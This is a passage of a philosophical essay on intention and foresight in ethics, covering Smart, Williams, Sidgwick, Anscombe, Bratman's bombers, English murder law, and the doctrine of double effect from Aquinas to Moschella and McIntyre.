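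Smart held that praising someone is an act and that we should judge it by its consequences, like any other act. He took this idea from Sidgwick, who said we should consider the usefulness of the praise rather than of the quality we are praising. In one of Smart's examples, a sailor captures an enemy submarine commander in a just war. The commander's skill has done only harm, but the sailor is right to honour him, because the sailor's own crew will then want to be as brave and capable.

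Smart separates how wrong an act is from how much the person who did it is to blame. In the nursery rhyme, a blacksmith leaves out a horseshoe nail, and as a result a horse, its rider, a battle and finally a kingdom are lost. Smart says the blacksmith's carelessness was very wrong but hardly blameworthy, since he could not have known what depended on one nail. Someone else had also been careless and left the army a cannon short. With that cannon, the army would have won the battle anyway. The blacksmith's mistake would then not have been very wrong, but he would have been exactly as much to blame.

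This answers the critics who say that utilitarians must blame people for bad luck. However, Smart went further and said we should stop asking who was responsible and ask whom it would be useful to blame. Abelard thought the penance given to the mother who smothered her baby was useful, but that she was innocent. If we ask only whether the penance was useful, we cannot say what troubles us about it.

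Consequentialists about acts don't have to agree with Smart about blame. They could say that results determine whether an act is right and that intention determines whether the agent is to blame. Most people don't seem to judge this way. In Cushman's experiment, results affected judgements of blame much more than judgements of wrongness.

### Intentions as part of the outcome

A consequentialist could instead reject the third premise and say that a bad intention is bad in itself. McMahan (2009), in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, shows that a bad intention could then make an act impermissible. Suppose a woman can move her body in a way that will have both good and bad effects, and nothing else she could do would be better overall. Many consequentialists would agree that it is better for her to do this with only good intentions than to do it in order to cause the bad effects.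 If so, acting with the bad intention produces a slightly worse outcome than she could have produced. For a consequentialist, only the best act is permissible, so she may not act with the bad intention.

Bentham could not have accepted this, since an intention is neither a pleasure nor a pain. Consequentialists who think that other things matter too, such as virtue or justice, can accept it. But it gives intention a smaller role than it seems to. If the effects of the movement are worth 100 and a bad intention takes away 1, the woman can produce 100 by acting with a good intention, 99 by acting with a bad one, and 0 by doing nothing. But we cannot usually change our intentions just by deciding to. If she can't change hers, her choice is between 99 and 0, and she should act even with the bad intention.

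Making bad intentions count for more doesn't help. If a bad intention took away 150, she should do nothing, even though other people would be much worse off. And if she could stop two strangers from acting on equally bad intentions by acting on one herself, she ought to do it. On this view, the world should contain fewer bad intentions, whoever has them. But someone who thinks it wrong to *act* with a bad intention usually means that she must not do it herself.

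### Answering for what other people do

Williams's best-known objection also concerns whether it matters who does something. He argues that if only outcomes count, I am just as responsible for what I allow or fail to prevent as for what I do. He calls this negative responsibility.

In one of Bernard Williams's examples, Jim, a botanist on an expedition, arrives in a small South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers as a warning to protesters. The captain offers Jim, as an honoured guest, the privilege of shooting one of them. If Jim accepts, the other nineteen will go free, but if he refuses, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty. The villagers beg him to accept. In the other example, George, a chemist with small children, badly needs a job. He can have one in a laboratory that works on chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he turns it down,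 the job will go to someone who will pursue the research with more enthusiasm.

Williams thinks that a utilitarian must find both cases easy, and tell Jim to shoot and George to take the job. He doubts that this is right for George. He allows that it may be right for Jim, but denies that it is *obviously* right. He says the utilitarian leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what he himself does. If Jim refuses, the villagers' relatives will truthfully tell him that he could have prevented the deaths. But he doesn't make Pedro shoot anyone, and the captain would be lying if he told Jim "you leave me with no alternative".

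A consequentialist can reply that it would be self-indulgent for Jim to keep his own hands clean when nineteen more people would die as a result. Williams answers that this begs the question. If Jim's horror at shooting a villager were merely an unpleasant feeling, it would count for very little against nineteen lives. But it expresses his belief that shooting the man would be wrong, and calling him squeamish does not show that the belief is false.

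One better reply for the consequentialist is that we often treat allowing a harm as being as bad as doing it. A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* gives the example of a baby who slips under the bathwater. I might be just as responsible for its death if I don't pull it out as if I had pushed it under. But the handout also notes that one can accept this and still deny that I am as responsible for what *other people* do when I could have stopped them. In the baby example no one else does the harm, as Pedro would in Jim's case, so it does not settle that case.

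Another reply uses Smart's distinction between evaluating acts and evaluating agents. A consequentialist can say that Jim's refusal would be as wrong as killing nineteen people, but that Jim would be much less to blame than Pedro, because someone who will not shoot an innocent man is not usually dangerous and we have good reason to encourage that reluctance. This answers much of the objection, since negative responsibility seems outrageous partly because it suggests that Jim would be no better than a murderer.

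It also helps the consequentialist that many people who are not consequentialists agree that Jim may shoot. McMahan says that most of us think this permissible because the man he shoots would otherwise have died in the same way at the same time. George's case is harder for the consequentialist. Nobody is begging him to take the job, and the only good he can do by taking it is to work on weapons a little more slowly than his rival would.

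Jim's choice also involves a difference in intention. If he shoots, he intends one man's death as a means of saving the others, whereas if he refuses, he foresees twenty deaths but intends none. A consequentialist does not count this difference as a reason to refuse.

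## The difference between intending and foreseeing

Jim can refuse to shoot without intending the villagers' deaths only if it is possible to foresee a result without intending it. In *Methods of Ethics* (1874), Sidgwick proposed that in exact moral or legal discussion we should count as intended every consequence that an agent foresees as certain or probable. If refusing is an act, Jim would then intend one death if he shot and twenty if he refused. Alice, who spends the last of her cash on the runaway's bus ticket, would intend to go hungry.

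Sidgwick's reason was that we cannot escape responsibility for a bad result by pleading that we did not want it, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. If we foresee the result and act anyway, we have chosen it along with the results we wanted. He admitted that people usually mean desired results when they speak of an intention, and he used "motive" for the desired results or the desire for them. A man who commits perjury to save his father's life therefore has a good motive and a wrong intention.

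Sidgwick was free to define his terms as he liked, but his reason for the definition is a moral claim that can mean two things. The weaker reading is that not wanting a harm does not fully excuse you for it. A factory owner who knows that his fumes are making the neighbours ill is still to blame, even if he only wanted to make paint. The much stronger reading is that not wanting the harm makes no difference to how responsible you are for it.

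### Anscombe's reply

Elizabeth Anscombe, a British Catholic philosopher, attacked the stronger claim in her essay *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958). She called Sidgwick's definition "obviously incorrect", although later experiments by Joshua Knobe suggest that people readily call a foreseen side effect intentional when it is harmful. She was more worried about the moral claim, which she restated without Sidgwick's use of "intention" as the view that a man is equally responsible for an effect he can foresee whether or not he intends it.

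Her example is a man responsible for supporting a child. It would be bad for him to stop because he no longer felt like paying, or in order to force someone else to do something, even something admirable. Now suppose he must either do something disgraceful or go to prison, and going to prison would end his support for the child. Most of us would not accuse him of abandoning his child if he chose prison. But if foreseeing a result is as bad as intending it, he is exactly as responsible for the child's loss as if he had stopped paying on purpose.

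Anscombe thought this would corrupt his reasoning. He would have to ask whether the disgraceful act was worse than deliberately abandoning a child. Abandoning a child may well be worse, so he would be inclined to do the disgraceful thing. Once he weighed his options this way, she argued, it would be reasonable for him to consider only their consequences, and not whether either act was bad in itself. If he judged that little harm would come of it, he could even do something much more disgraceful than abandoning a child. And if things went badly, he could excuse himself by saying he had not foreseen it.

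Anscombe held that people are responsible for the bad consequences of their bad actions but not for those of their good ones, and that they get no credit for the good consequences of bad actions. This is close to Kant's rule about the man who lies to the murderer at the door. For Anscombe, if a man supporting a child goes to prison rather than do something disgraceful, the child's hardship is not his fault. But if he does the disgraceful thing to keep supporting the child, he must answer for any harm that follows, whether or not he foresaw it.

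Anscombe invented the word "consequentialism" in this essay to name the moral philosophy that she thought Sidgwick's step had made possible. Cavanaugh (2016), in *Anscombe, Thomson, and Double Effect*, explains that for her, consequentialism differs from "old-fashioned" utilitarianism because it denies the distinction between intending and foreseeing. This is historically doubtful, because Bentham had already called foreseen deaths "obliquely" intentional, and the legal theorist John Austin taught in his 1828 lectures that foreseen results are intended. Cremaschi, in *Anscombe on Consequentialism and Absolute Prohibitions*, argues that she misunderstood how utilitarianism had developed.

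The argument has a gap. The man can accept that he is as responsible for what he foresees as for what he intends, and still think that the disgraceful act is bad in itself, whatever its results, and give that a lot of weight against the harm to the child. Judith Jarvis Thomson rejected consequentialism and also denied that the difference between intending and foreseeing affects whether an act is permissible. Philippa Foot, another critic of consequentialism, denied in 1967 that the difference mattered morally, but wrote in 1985 that she had been wrong.

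The point about excuses is also weaker than it looks, because the claim that we are responsible for what we foresee does not imply that we are responsible for nothing else. Sidgwick could still blame Bob for not paying attention, even though Bob did not foresee that the hamburger would make his children ill. Consequentialists who judge acts by the agent's evidence can say that a man who ignored obvious dangers acted wrongly, even if he sincerely expected no harm.

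Anscombe has a stronger case when it comes to prohibitions that hold whatever the consequences. *The Ethical Relevance of the Intended/Foreseen Distinction According to Anscombe* lists these first among the cases where she finds the difference morally important. She believed, for instance, that we must never choose to kill an innocent person, however good the purpose. We can always obey a rule against *intending* such a death, because we can always refrain. But sometimes an innocent person will die whatever we do, so we could not always obey a rule against every death we foresee. Anyone who believes in absolute prohibitions therefore needs the distinction, or something like it. This won't persuade people who think that every prohibition has exceptions.

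### How to tell an intention from a prediction

Anscombe's reply assumes that intending a result is a different state of mind from expecting it. Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* reprints a well-known example by the American philosopher Michael Bratman that varies this state of mind and keeps everything else the same. Two pilots at war with a country called Enemy plan raids that would weaken it equally. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school in order to kill the children and so terrify the population. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant, knowing that this will also destroy the school next door and kill the children. He has worried about this a great deal, but has concluded that the damage to Enemy's war effort outweighs this harm.

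Bratman says that Terror Bomber intends to kill the children and that Strategic Bomber seems not to. To explain why, he looks at how an intention affects a person's later thinking. According to Roughley's summary of Bratman's theory in *The Double Failure of 'Double Effect'*, someone who intends to do something ought to work out how to do it, avoid forming intentions that conflict with it, and try to bring it about.

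Terror Bomber has to work out how to kill the children, so he needs to know when they will be in class and which bombs will bring down the building. Strategic Bomber has to work out how to destroy the plant. He has no reason to plan the children's deaths, even though he is certain that they will die.

An intention also rules out plans that conflict with it. Suppose an officer proposes moving some troops the day before the raids, and both pilots realise that this would make Enemy evacuate the school. Terror Bomber has to oppose the proposal or give up his own plan. Strategic Bomber can welcome it, provided the plant will still be there to bomb. His belief that the children will die does restrict his plans, since he can't sensibly make one that depends on their being alive next week. But any firm belief about the future restricts plans in this way, and his belief gives him no reason to reject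 a proposal that would save them.

Finally, people adjust what they do to carry out their intentions. If Terror Bomber hears over the radio that the children have moved to a building across town, he changes course. On hearing the same news, Strategic Bomber still flies to the plant. If his bombs destroy the plant but leave the school standing, he does not turn back to bomb the school.

If Bratman is right, Sidgwick's definition groups together intending and foreseeing, which work differently, and being certain of a result does not turn foreseeing it into intending it. The marks describe what a rational person does, so they are not infallible. A lazy man can intend to mend the roof and never buy the tiles, although, as Kant would point out, we may begin to suspect that he only wishes it were mended. The marks also do not show whether the difference matters morally. Bratman says that we can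 recognise the ordinary distinction without thinking that it can bear so much moral weight.

### Would the plan have failed?

A quicker test is to imagine that the harm does not happen and ask whether the agent's plan has failed. If the school is empty, Terror Bomber has failed, because he has frightened far fewer people than he meant to. If the plant blows up while the children are away on a trip, Strategic Bomber has done everything he set out to do.

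This test tells a means from a side effect by keeping the agent's plan as it is and taking away only the harm. It is easy to confuse with asking whether the agent would have avoided the harm if he could. Terror Bomber might prefer to win the war without killing anyone, and might gladly call off the raid if someone showed him another way to frighten the population. That does not show the deaths are a side effect, since we often use means we would rather do without.

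What an agent intends also depends on the plan as the agent understands it. Roughley imagines that the pilot who bombs the munitions depot is wrong about what will end the war, and the enemy surrenders only because of the children's deaths. The pilot still did not intend those deaths, because he was not relying on them.

The test can go wrong even when we apply it carefully. Suppose a third pilot wants both to destroy the plant and to kill the children, and would have flown the mission for either reason alone. If he destroys the plant but the children survive, he has failed at one of the two things he was trying to do. We might still say that his plan succeeded, and wrongly conclude that he never intended to kill them. We should therefore ask whether *any part* of what he was trying to do has failed. A harder difficulty is the closeness problem, which arises when a harm is so closely connected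 to what someone intends that it seems it must count as intended too.

### Virtual certainty in English law

English courts have had to decide whether foreseeing a death can be enough for murder, which requires an intention to kill or to cause really serious injury. In Hyam's case (1974), a woman poured petrol through her rival's letter box and set fire to it. She said she meant only to frighten her rival, but two children died. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld her murder conviction by three votes to two. One judge in the majority thought it was enough that she foresaw death or serious injury as highly probable, another that she foresaw it as probable, and the third that she realised there was a serious risk of it. None of these tests requires the person to be certain of the result, and neither does Sidgwick's definition.

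The House of Lords later narrowed the test in *Regina v. Woollin* (1998). A man had lost his temper and thrown his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, fracturing the baby's skull and killing him. The prosecution accepted that he had not wanted to kill or seriously injure his son. The trial judge told the jury that they could find the intention required for murder if the father must have realised that there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury, and they convicted him. The House of Lords replaced the murder conviction with one for manslaughter. Lord Steyn, who gave the main judgment, said that "substantial risk" blurred the line between intention and recklessness. He approved a direction that juries may not find intention unless death or serious injury was virtually certain to result from what the defendant did and the defendant realised this.

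Lord Steyn accepted that a terrorist whose bomb kills a member of the bomb disposal team may not be guilty of murder, even if he thought the death quite likely, because he did not foresee it as a virtual certainty. Lord Steyn thought this tolerable because a court can give a life sentence for manslaughter.

It is disputed whether the rule treats foresight as intention or only as evidence of it, partly because the judgment supports both readings. Lord Steyn wrote that, under the direction, "a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result". That sounds like a definition, and a narrower version of Sidgwick's. But the direction sets out when jurors may *not* find intention, and never requires them to find it. An earlier version used "infer", which suggests working out a separate state of mind from the evidence. Lord Steyn changed it to "find" to make the direction clearer.

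In 2003 the Court of Appeal held that the rule was one of evidence and that a trial judge had gone too far by treating it as a rule of law. The two defendants had thrown a youth from a bridge into a river. The court decided that the judge's error had caused no injustice and let the murder convictions stand. So a jury that is sure the defendant foresaw a virtually certain death may, but does not have to, find that he intended it.

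This leaves unclear what the jury should look for. If intending means trying to bring something about, foresight is sometimes poor evidence of it. Strategic Bomber is certain that the children will die, but he is not trying to kill them. If intending means something wider, the judges have not said what it requires beyond foresight. In practice the rule lets jurors decide whether someone who knew what would happen deserves to be called a murderer, which is a moral judgement as well as a finding about his state of mind.

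Parliament could settle the matter, but it has never defined murder in a statute, as Rozenberg notes in *Murder, she wrote*. In 2026 the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, provisionally proposed an offence of first-degree murder for people who unlawfully kill with the intention to kill. The number of killers this offence would cover depends on whether juries can still find intention from foresight alone. The consultation ended on 30 September and the Commission is now analysing the responses, according to its *Law of homicide*.

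### Accepting a harm

Roughley thinks that philosophers have been wrong to contrast intention with foresight. To foresee something is only to have a belief about the future, and we can foresee a storm that we can do nothing about. Strategic Bomber does more than foresee the children's deaths, because he believes that they will die if he bombs the plant and then decides to bomb it.

In Roughley's example, Gill drinks several gins to get drunk, knowing that she risks an awful hangover. She doesn't intend the hangover, but if she is at all rational, she can't treat it as something she merely predicts, as she might predict someone else's. She is *accepting* the risk. She would rather get drunk without the hangover, but that preference only concerns what she would choose in different circumstances. In these circumstances, she has chosen to get drunk together with the risk of a hangover.

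To this extent Roughley agrees with Sidgwick, who said that we choose the unwanted results along with the wanted ones. Bratman replies that we can choose a package without intending everything in it, because we need not go on to pursue each part. Roughley answers that Strategic Bomber intends the package, "destroy the plant and kill the children", without intending the children's deaths on their own. The bomber aims at the part he takes to be his reason for choosing the whole. He drops the bombs because they will destroy the plant, and accepts that they will also kill the children.

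The same difference appears in what people hope for, even when they are not acting. Polly is following an election in a distant country. She wants one party to win because she thinks its economic policy will end the country's poverty, although she expects it to repress people. We would say that she hopes the party wins, but not that she hopes for the repression, which she accepts as part of the result she prefers.

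Roughley argues that we are no less responsible for a harm we accept than for one we aim at. He thinks that responsibility depends on control, and that the more probable we think a result is, the more we take it to depend on what we do. If both pilots are certain that the children will die, they have the same control over whether it happens. We may think otherwise because the harms people accept are often less certain than the results they aim at. A harm that can come about only through the agent's success can't be more likely than that success. If a pilot has a 90% chance of destroying the plant, and the explosion would then have an 80% chance of destroying the school, which is otherwise safe, the chance that he destroys the school is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%.

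Accepting a harm can also be a worse attitude than intending one. Roughley points out that Strategic Bomber need not be reluctant. He might not care about the children, or he might be a sadist who bombs the plant for military reasons and is delighted that they will die. Terror Bomber might have decided to kill them only after agonising over it, because he believed nothing else would end the war. If all we know is that a pilot did not intend the deaths, we don't know whether he would have taken the trouble to avoid them.

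But these cases compare a callous man who accepts the deaths with a troubled man who intends them, so the men differ in two ways at once. The cases show that intending a harm is not always the worse attitude, but not whether it makes a difference when the two men are equally troubled. Roughley grants that we generally think better of someone who reluctantly accepts a harm than of someone who makes it his reason for acting. He treats this as a judgement about the two men's attitudes, and thinks it a mistake to apply it to what they did.

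## The doctrine of double effect

Suppose Roughley is wrong, and intending a harm can be worse than accepting it even when two agents are equally reluctant. We then need to know when accepting the harm is permissible. The best-known answer is the doctrine of double effect, which permits some harms as side effects but not as ends or means. It grew out of a medieval discussion of whether a man may kill someone who attacks him.

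### Aquinas on self-defence

Augustine, a bishop in Roman North Africa, taught that a private person may not kill an attacker to save his own life. He allowed soldiers and officials to kill because they did it for other people, but he thought anyone who killed for his own sake was too attached to himself. Thomas Aquinas took up the question in the early 1270s in *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense*, an article of his *Summa Theologiae*.

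Aquinas observed that one act can have two effects, only one of which the agent intends, and held that the intended effect determines what kind of act it is. A man who fights off an attacker may save his own life and also kill the attacker. If he intends only to save himself, his act is lawful, because it is natural for everything to preserve its own existence. Aquinas added that the man may not use more force than his defence requires or intend to kill, even to defend himself. He allowed soldiers and officers of the law to intend to kill if they do it for the public good. He could also agree with Augustine's objection to killing in self-defence, which he took to apply only to people who intend the death.

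Aquinas did not say whether a man defending himself may strike a blow that he *knows* will kill. On a permissive reading he may, so long as he does not intend the death. On a more restrictive reading, Aquinas is mainly warning people against excessive force, which they are likely to use if killing is their aim. Reichberg (2019), in *Restrictive versus Permissive Double Effect*, calls the permissive reading a misreading. He thinks Aquinas wanted to remind people that they are responsible for the harms they foresee, though in a different way from the harms they choose.

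Aquinas's text partly supports both sides. He writes that defending oneself "sometimes" leads to a death, which suggests a risk rather than a certainty. In the next article he says that someone who kills by chance is still guilty if he did not take enough care. But he also says that nobody has to give up moderate self-defence to avoid killing the attacker, and a person can face that choice only if he realises that he might kill. So Aquinas allowed moderate self-defence even when the defender foresees at least a risk of killing. The *Catechism of the Catholic Church* quotes the article on self-defence to support the view that someone who has to strike a lethal blow to defend himself is not guilty of murder.

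Aquinas's argument concerns attackers. Weiss (2017) argues that Aquinas thought it unlawful to foreseeably cause an innocent person's death, even without intending it. If so, Aquinas would have rejected many later uses of his argument.

Scholars also disagree about what Aquinas meant by "intend". Vicente Alonso, a Jesuit who published a dissertation on the subject in 1937, thought that Aquinas used the word only for a person's ultimate end. On this reading, a defender could choose the attacker's death as his means of surviving, and would do wrong only if he killed for the sake of killing. If so, Aquinas was not stating the doctrine of double effect, which forbids using harm as a means. Mangan, in *An Historical Analysis of the Principle of Double Effect* (1949), replied that elsewhere in the *Summa* Aquinas says we also intend the intermediate ends that lead to our ultimate one. Mangan added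 that Aquinas allows officials to kill intentionally only for the common good, so their killing is a means. When Aquinas denies private people this permission, he is presumably forbidding them to kill as a means.

Mangan seems to me to have the stronger argument, but on his reading Aquinas's rule is stricter than most of us would accept. A woman who shoots to kill because she believes a wounded attacker would keep coming intends his death, so Aquinas would have to condemn her. *A Defense of St. Thomas and the Principle of Double Effect* concludes that Aquinas was wrong to apply the doctrine to most kinds of personal self-defence. Moschella (2023), in *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect*, replies that a defender usually needs only to make the attacker harmless. If the blow stuns him and does no lasting damage, the defender has achieved his aim.

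The doctrine took its modern form slowly. In the early sixteenth century Cardinal Cajetan, a commentator on the *Summa*, compared the attacker's death to the weakness caused by a medicine that cures the patient. He also extended the argument to innocent people, holding that a judge like Abelard's, who has to condemn a man he knows to be innocent, kills him only incidentally, in doing his public duty. According to Mangan, the first general statement of the doctrine came in 1647 from Domingo de Santa Teresa, a theologian of the Salamanca school, who was considering when one may permit illicit sexual pleasure.

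### Four conditions and two bombers

Mangan's own statement of the doctrine has become standard. An act that the agent foresees will have both a good and a bad effect is permissible if it meets four conditions:

1. The act in itself is good, or at least morally indifferent.
2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
4. The agent has a serious enough reason for allowing the bad effect.

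We can apply these to Bratman's two pilots, assuming their side is fighting a just war. Terror Bomber wants to kill the schoolchildren. Strategic Bomber, whom most writers on the doctrine call the tactical bomber, wants to destroy the munitions plant next door.

**The act in itself.** *The Principle of Double Effect* (Murphy 2013) takes this to mean the type of act. It cannot mean the bare movement of pressing a release button, which is neither good nor bad. Attacking an arms plant in a just war is a permissible type of act, so the tactical bomber meets the condition. Killing children is not, so the terror bomber fails it. But describing his act as killing children already relies on his intention, since he would have met the condition if we had described it as "bombing an enemy building". The condition depends less on intention in a case like that of Sidgwick's perjurer. Someone who thinks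 it always wrong to lie under oath will say that the man may not do it to save his father, however small the side effects.

**The intention.** Mangan takes this condition to concern the agent's ultimate end. Both pilots want to win the war, so the terror bomber also meets the condition if he regrets the killing. A pilot who bombs the plant partly because he wants the children dead fails it.

The two pilots differ in their means. The terror bomber needs the deaths to cause fear, and the fear to weaken the enemy. The tactical bomber does not need the deaths, because they do nothing to stop the plant making munitions. The order of the effects does not matter. If the tactical bomber's first bomb hit the school and his second hit the plant, the children would die before the plant was destroyed, but he still would not have used their deaths to destroy it.

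**Proportionality.** The two raids would weaken the enemy equally, so if they also kill the same number of children, either both meet this condition or both fail it. The tactical bomber may fail it, as in Moschella's example of a tiny munitions factory of no strategic importance in the middle of a crowded city. Domingo and his colleagues said that the reason for acting has to be stronger when the harm is worse, when it is more certain, and when there are fewer ways to prevent it after the act.

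Moschella thinks the proportionality condition usually can't be applied by adding up the good and subtracting the bad, as many people read it, because goods such as life, knowledge and friendship have no common unit. She asks instead whether it is fair to the victims to accept the harm. A commander could ask himself whether he would still order the raid if the building next to the plant were a prison camp full of his own country's soldiers. If not, he is giving the enemy's civilians too little weight. This test is good at detecting ordinary partiality, but a commander ruthless enough to sacrifice his own men would pass it, just as Hare's Nazi passes the Golden Rule.

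### Absolute and comparative versions

Catholic moralists have traditionally held that intending an innocent person's death is wrong whatever the gain. On this absolute version of the doctrine, the terror bomber may not kill one child even if doing so would end the war. This version rests on the idea that we may not do evil so that good may come of it, which philosophers call the Pauline principle after Paul's letter to the Romans. The principle still has defenders, including Christophe de Ray (*In Defence of the Pauline Principle*, 2025).

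We cannot apply the Pauline principle until we know what counts as doing evil. Under the doctrine of double effect, causing an innocent death counts as doing evil in this sense only if the death is intended. If every act that causes an innocent death were evil, the tactical bomber would be as guilty as the terror bomber. But as Murphy points out, following Suzanne Uniacke, the doctrine does not itself tell us which acts are always wrong, so we have to learn that from some other part of morality. Murphy doubts that the doctrine would have any use if no acts were always wrong.

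On the comparative version, the doctrine does affect which acts are permissible, because a harm needs a stronger justification when we intend it than when we cause it as a side effect. Suppose that saving three people would justify causing one death as a side effect, but that only saving fifteen would justify killing one person as a means. Jim, whom the captain has invited to shoot one villager and save nineteen, could then accept. On the absolute version he must refuse, although most of us think he may shoot. The philosopher Warren Quinn, who reformulated the doctrine in terms of how an agent uses his victims, also had a comparative version in mind.

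The comparative version fits our reactions better but is harder to apply, because it relies on a pair of thresholds that we cannot look up. If we set them by consulting our reactions to cases, we can hardly use the doctrine to explain those reactions. The doctrine might still be informative, since the same two thresholds would have to fit a great many cases.

### Three misreadings, and a further demand

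People sometimes think that the doctrine excuses any harm the agent did not intend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a doctor who treats the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine. He may intend only to relieve the pain, but that is no reason to let someone die. (The harder case is a patient who is already dying.)

Uwe Steinhoff, a critic of the doctrine, gives an example that could lead to a similar mistake. A client pays Alan to burn down a house, and Alan does it, knowing that someone inside will die. Another client pays Bobby to kill the person inside, and Bobby does it by burning down the house. Both men regret the death but want the money. Steinhoff sees no moral difference between them, and Moschella agrees that they are equally to blame. Her view allows this, because it is also wrong to accept a death as a side effect for money. On the comparative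 version of the doctrine, too, we should expect intention to affect what is permissible only when the agent's reason is good enough to justify causing the harm as a side effect but not as a means, and Alan and Bobby have no such reason.

The doctrine's distinction between intended and merely foreseen harm is independent of the distinction between doing harm and allowing it, although another misreading equates the two. The tactical bomber causes the children's deaths without intending them. A man who watches his rich uncle choke, and does nothing because he hopes to inherit, intends the death but only allows it.

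The doctrine applies only to harms that we have some independent reason to think we may not intend, such as the death of an innocent person. It does not forbid intending any harm at all. Surgeons amputate limbs to save lives. A dentist who probes a tooth and asks the patient where it hurts is trying to cause pain so that she can find out which tooth to treat, though she may be sorry to cause it.

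Michael Walzer, an American political theorist, argued in 1977 that it is not enough to avoid intending harm. Someone who causes harm as a side effect, he said, must also be willing to accept extra risk, or give up some of the benefit, to reduce it. The tactical bomber might have to fly lower, where he can aim better but the enemy's guns can reach him, or attack at night when the school is empty, even if he does less damage to the plant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests adding the duty to minimise harm as a separate condition.

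Walzer's demand answers part of Roughley's worry that a pilot might not intend the deaths and yet not care about them, because a pilot who doesn't care will not risk his plane to prevent them. But a terror bomber who regrets the killing could also take risks to keep the deaths to the minimum his plan requires. He can't try to prevent them all, because then his plan would not work.

### Why intention should matter

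None of this explains why it should matter so much whether a death is a means or a side effect. The fullest explanation comes from a group of Catholic philosophers, chiefly Germain Grisez, John Finnis and Joseph Boyle, who revived the medieval theory of natural law. Moschella sets out their case.

They begin with a list of basic goods, such as life and health, knowledge, friendship, and excellence in work and play. These goods are worth having for their own sake and give everyone reasons to act. Acting morally means choosing in a way compatible with caring about all these goods in all people. A researcher who infects people with a deadly germ to study the disease is pursuing a real good, knowledge, but shows no regard for his subjects' lives.

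Grisez argued that someone who chooses to destroy a basic good, such as life, sets his will against it, even if he does so only as a means and with regret. Intending to kill is therefore always wrong. Grisez applied this more strictly than Aquinas had, holding that even soldiers and executioners could be justified only if they were defending the community and did not, strictly speaking, intend to kill.

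Moschella gives three reasons why someone who accepts a death as a side effect does not set his will against life, even though he too chooses to do what will destroy a life.

Finnis says that we shape ourselves around what we choose. Grisez says that a man who intends to kill "accepts the identity of killer as an aspect of his moral self", whereas a man who only wants to save his own life need not. This applies to means as well as ends. A spy who kills his girlfriend because she has found out who he is may grieve, but he has still made killing her his aim.

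Choosing to kill plausibly changes a person's character, but accepting deaths as a side effect may change it too, as when a commander approves raids every week knowing that each will kill a few families. Moschella agrees that callousness about side effects can be as bad as intending harm, or worse. It also seems odd to explain the wrong of killing by what it does to the killer. The child's complaint against the terror bomber is that he killed her, and the effect on his character seems irrelevant to that complaint.

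Moschella argues that the strictest rules should govern our choices, because what we set our will on is completely up to us, while what then happens also depends on other causes and other people. But the distinction between choices and results is not the same as the distinction between intended and accepted deaths. The terror bomber doesn't fully control the result, since his bombs may miss. And the tactical bomber's decision to go ahead, knowing that the children will die, is as much up to him as anything the terror bomber decides.

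**Only intended harms can always be avoided.** If I turn down a dinner invitation to spend the evening writing, I neglect a friendship for the sake of knowledge. Moschella thinks every real choice is like this, because if one option had all the benefits of the others and more, there would be nothing to choose between. So we cannot avoid damaging some basic goods as a side effect of pursuing others, and a rule against all such damage would be impossible to keep. But we can always keep a rule against intending it, as Anscombe also saw.

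This is the best of the three reasons, but it does not apply only to rules about intention. With rare exceptions, we could also obey a rule against *knowingly causing* an innocent person's death, since we could refrain from acting. This is roughly the rule that Weiss finds in Aquinas. It would forbid tactical bombing as well as terror bombing and make modern war very hard to justify, but pacifists already live by a stricter rule. The argument also assumes that there are absolute prohibitions, and shows only what they would have to be like.

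Moschella would not be surprised if people who reject her theory find these reasons weak. She thinks the doctrine depends on some natural-law theory in which an agent's intention helps to define the acts that are always wrong, so someone who likes the doctrine but not the theory should give up the doctrine or reconsider the theory. That conclusion seems too quick for the comparative version, which doesn't need absolute prohibitions. But anyone who prefers that version still has to explain why intended harms should be harder to justify than merely foreseen ones.

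### The soldier and the grenade

Mangan took one of his examples from the First Book of Maccabees. In a battle, a Jewish fighter named Eleazar sees an elephant in royal harness and thinks the enemy king is riding it. He runs underneath and stabs it, foreseeing that it will fall on him and kill him. The doctrine fits this case well because his death does nothing to bring down the elephant, and he would have accomplished just as much if he had rolled clear in time.

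Philosophers often discuss a soldier who throws himself on a live grenade to save his comrades. Defenders of the doctrine want to call him a hero and not a suicide, because he foresees his death without intending it. On Moschella's account, an intention covers only the agent's end and the steps he believes are necessary to reach it. The soldier's end is to save his comrades, and his means is to absorb the blast with his body. His death is almost certain to follow, but it is not one of the steps, because his plan would still succeed if he somehow survived.

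Alison McIntyre, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the doctrine, disagrees. She accepts that the soldier does not intend to die, but argues that he does intend to put himself in mortal danger, because drawing the danger onto himself is how he protects the others. She says the same of a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a dying patient. The surgeon chooses the operation because it is less dangerous than the disease, so the risk is part of the treatment and not a side effect. McIntyre concludes that the doctrine cannot explain why these acts are permissible.

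A defender of the doctrine could reply that it only needs to determine whether the soldier breaks the rule against intending an innocent death, and McIntyre agrees that he doesn't. Whether the act is a good idea is a separate question, which we can settle by pointing out that the soldier saves several lives and risks only his own.

McIntyre borrows an argument from the philosopher Shelly Kagan that is harder to answer. Suppose that another man shoves the soldier onto the grenade. We would say that this man intended to harm the soldier as a means of saving the others. But his plan has the same steps as the hero's, since in both a body covers the grenade and muffles the blast, and the comrades survive. It seems that either both men intend the harm or neither does.

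Moschella would have to say that neither does. She takes this line about a well-known case in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a fat man off a bridge into its path. In her view, someone who pushes him intends to block the trolley with his body and does not intend his death. She holds that the push is wrong because it is unfair to force the man to do this, and that he would be a hero if he jumped of his own accord. Her answer is consistent, but many people think this is one of the clearest cases of wrongly using someone's death as a means, and on her account the rule against intending death does not explain why the push is wrong.

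This gives some support to McIntyre's more general suspicion that the traditional examples may have nothing in common except that each is an exception to the ban on killing, and that a different principle justifies each one. Consent matters for the soldier and the surgeon's patient, for instance, but not for a man fighting off a murderer.

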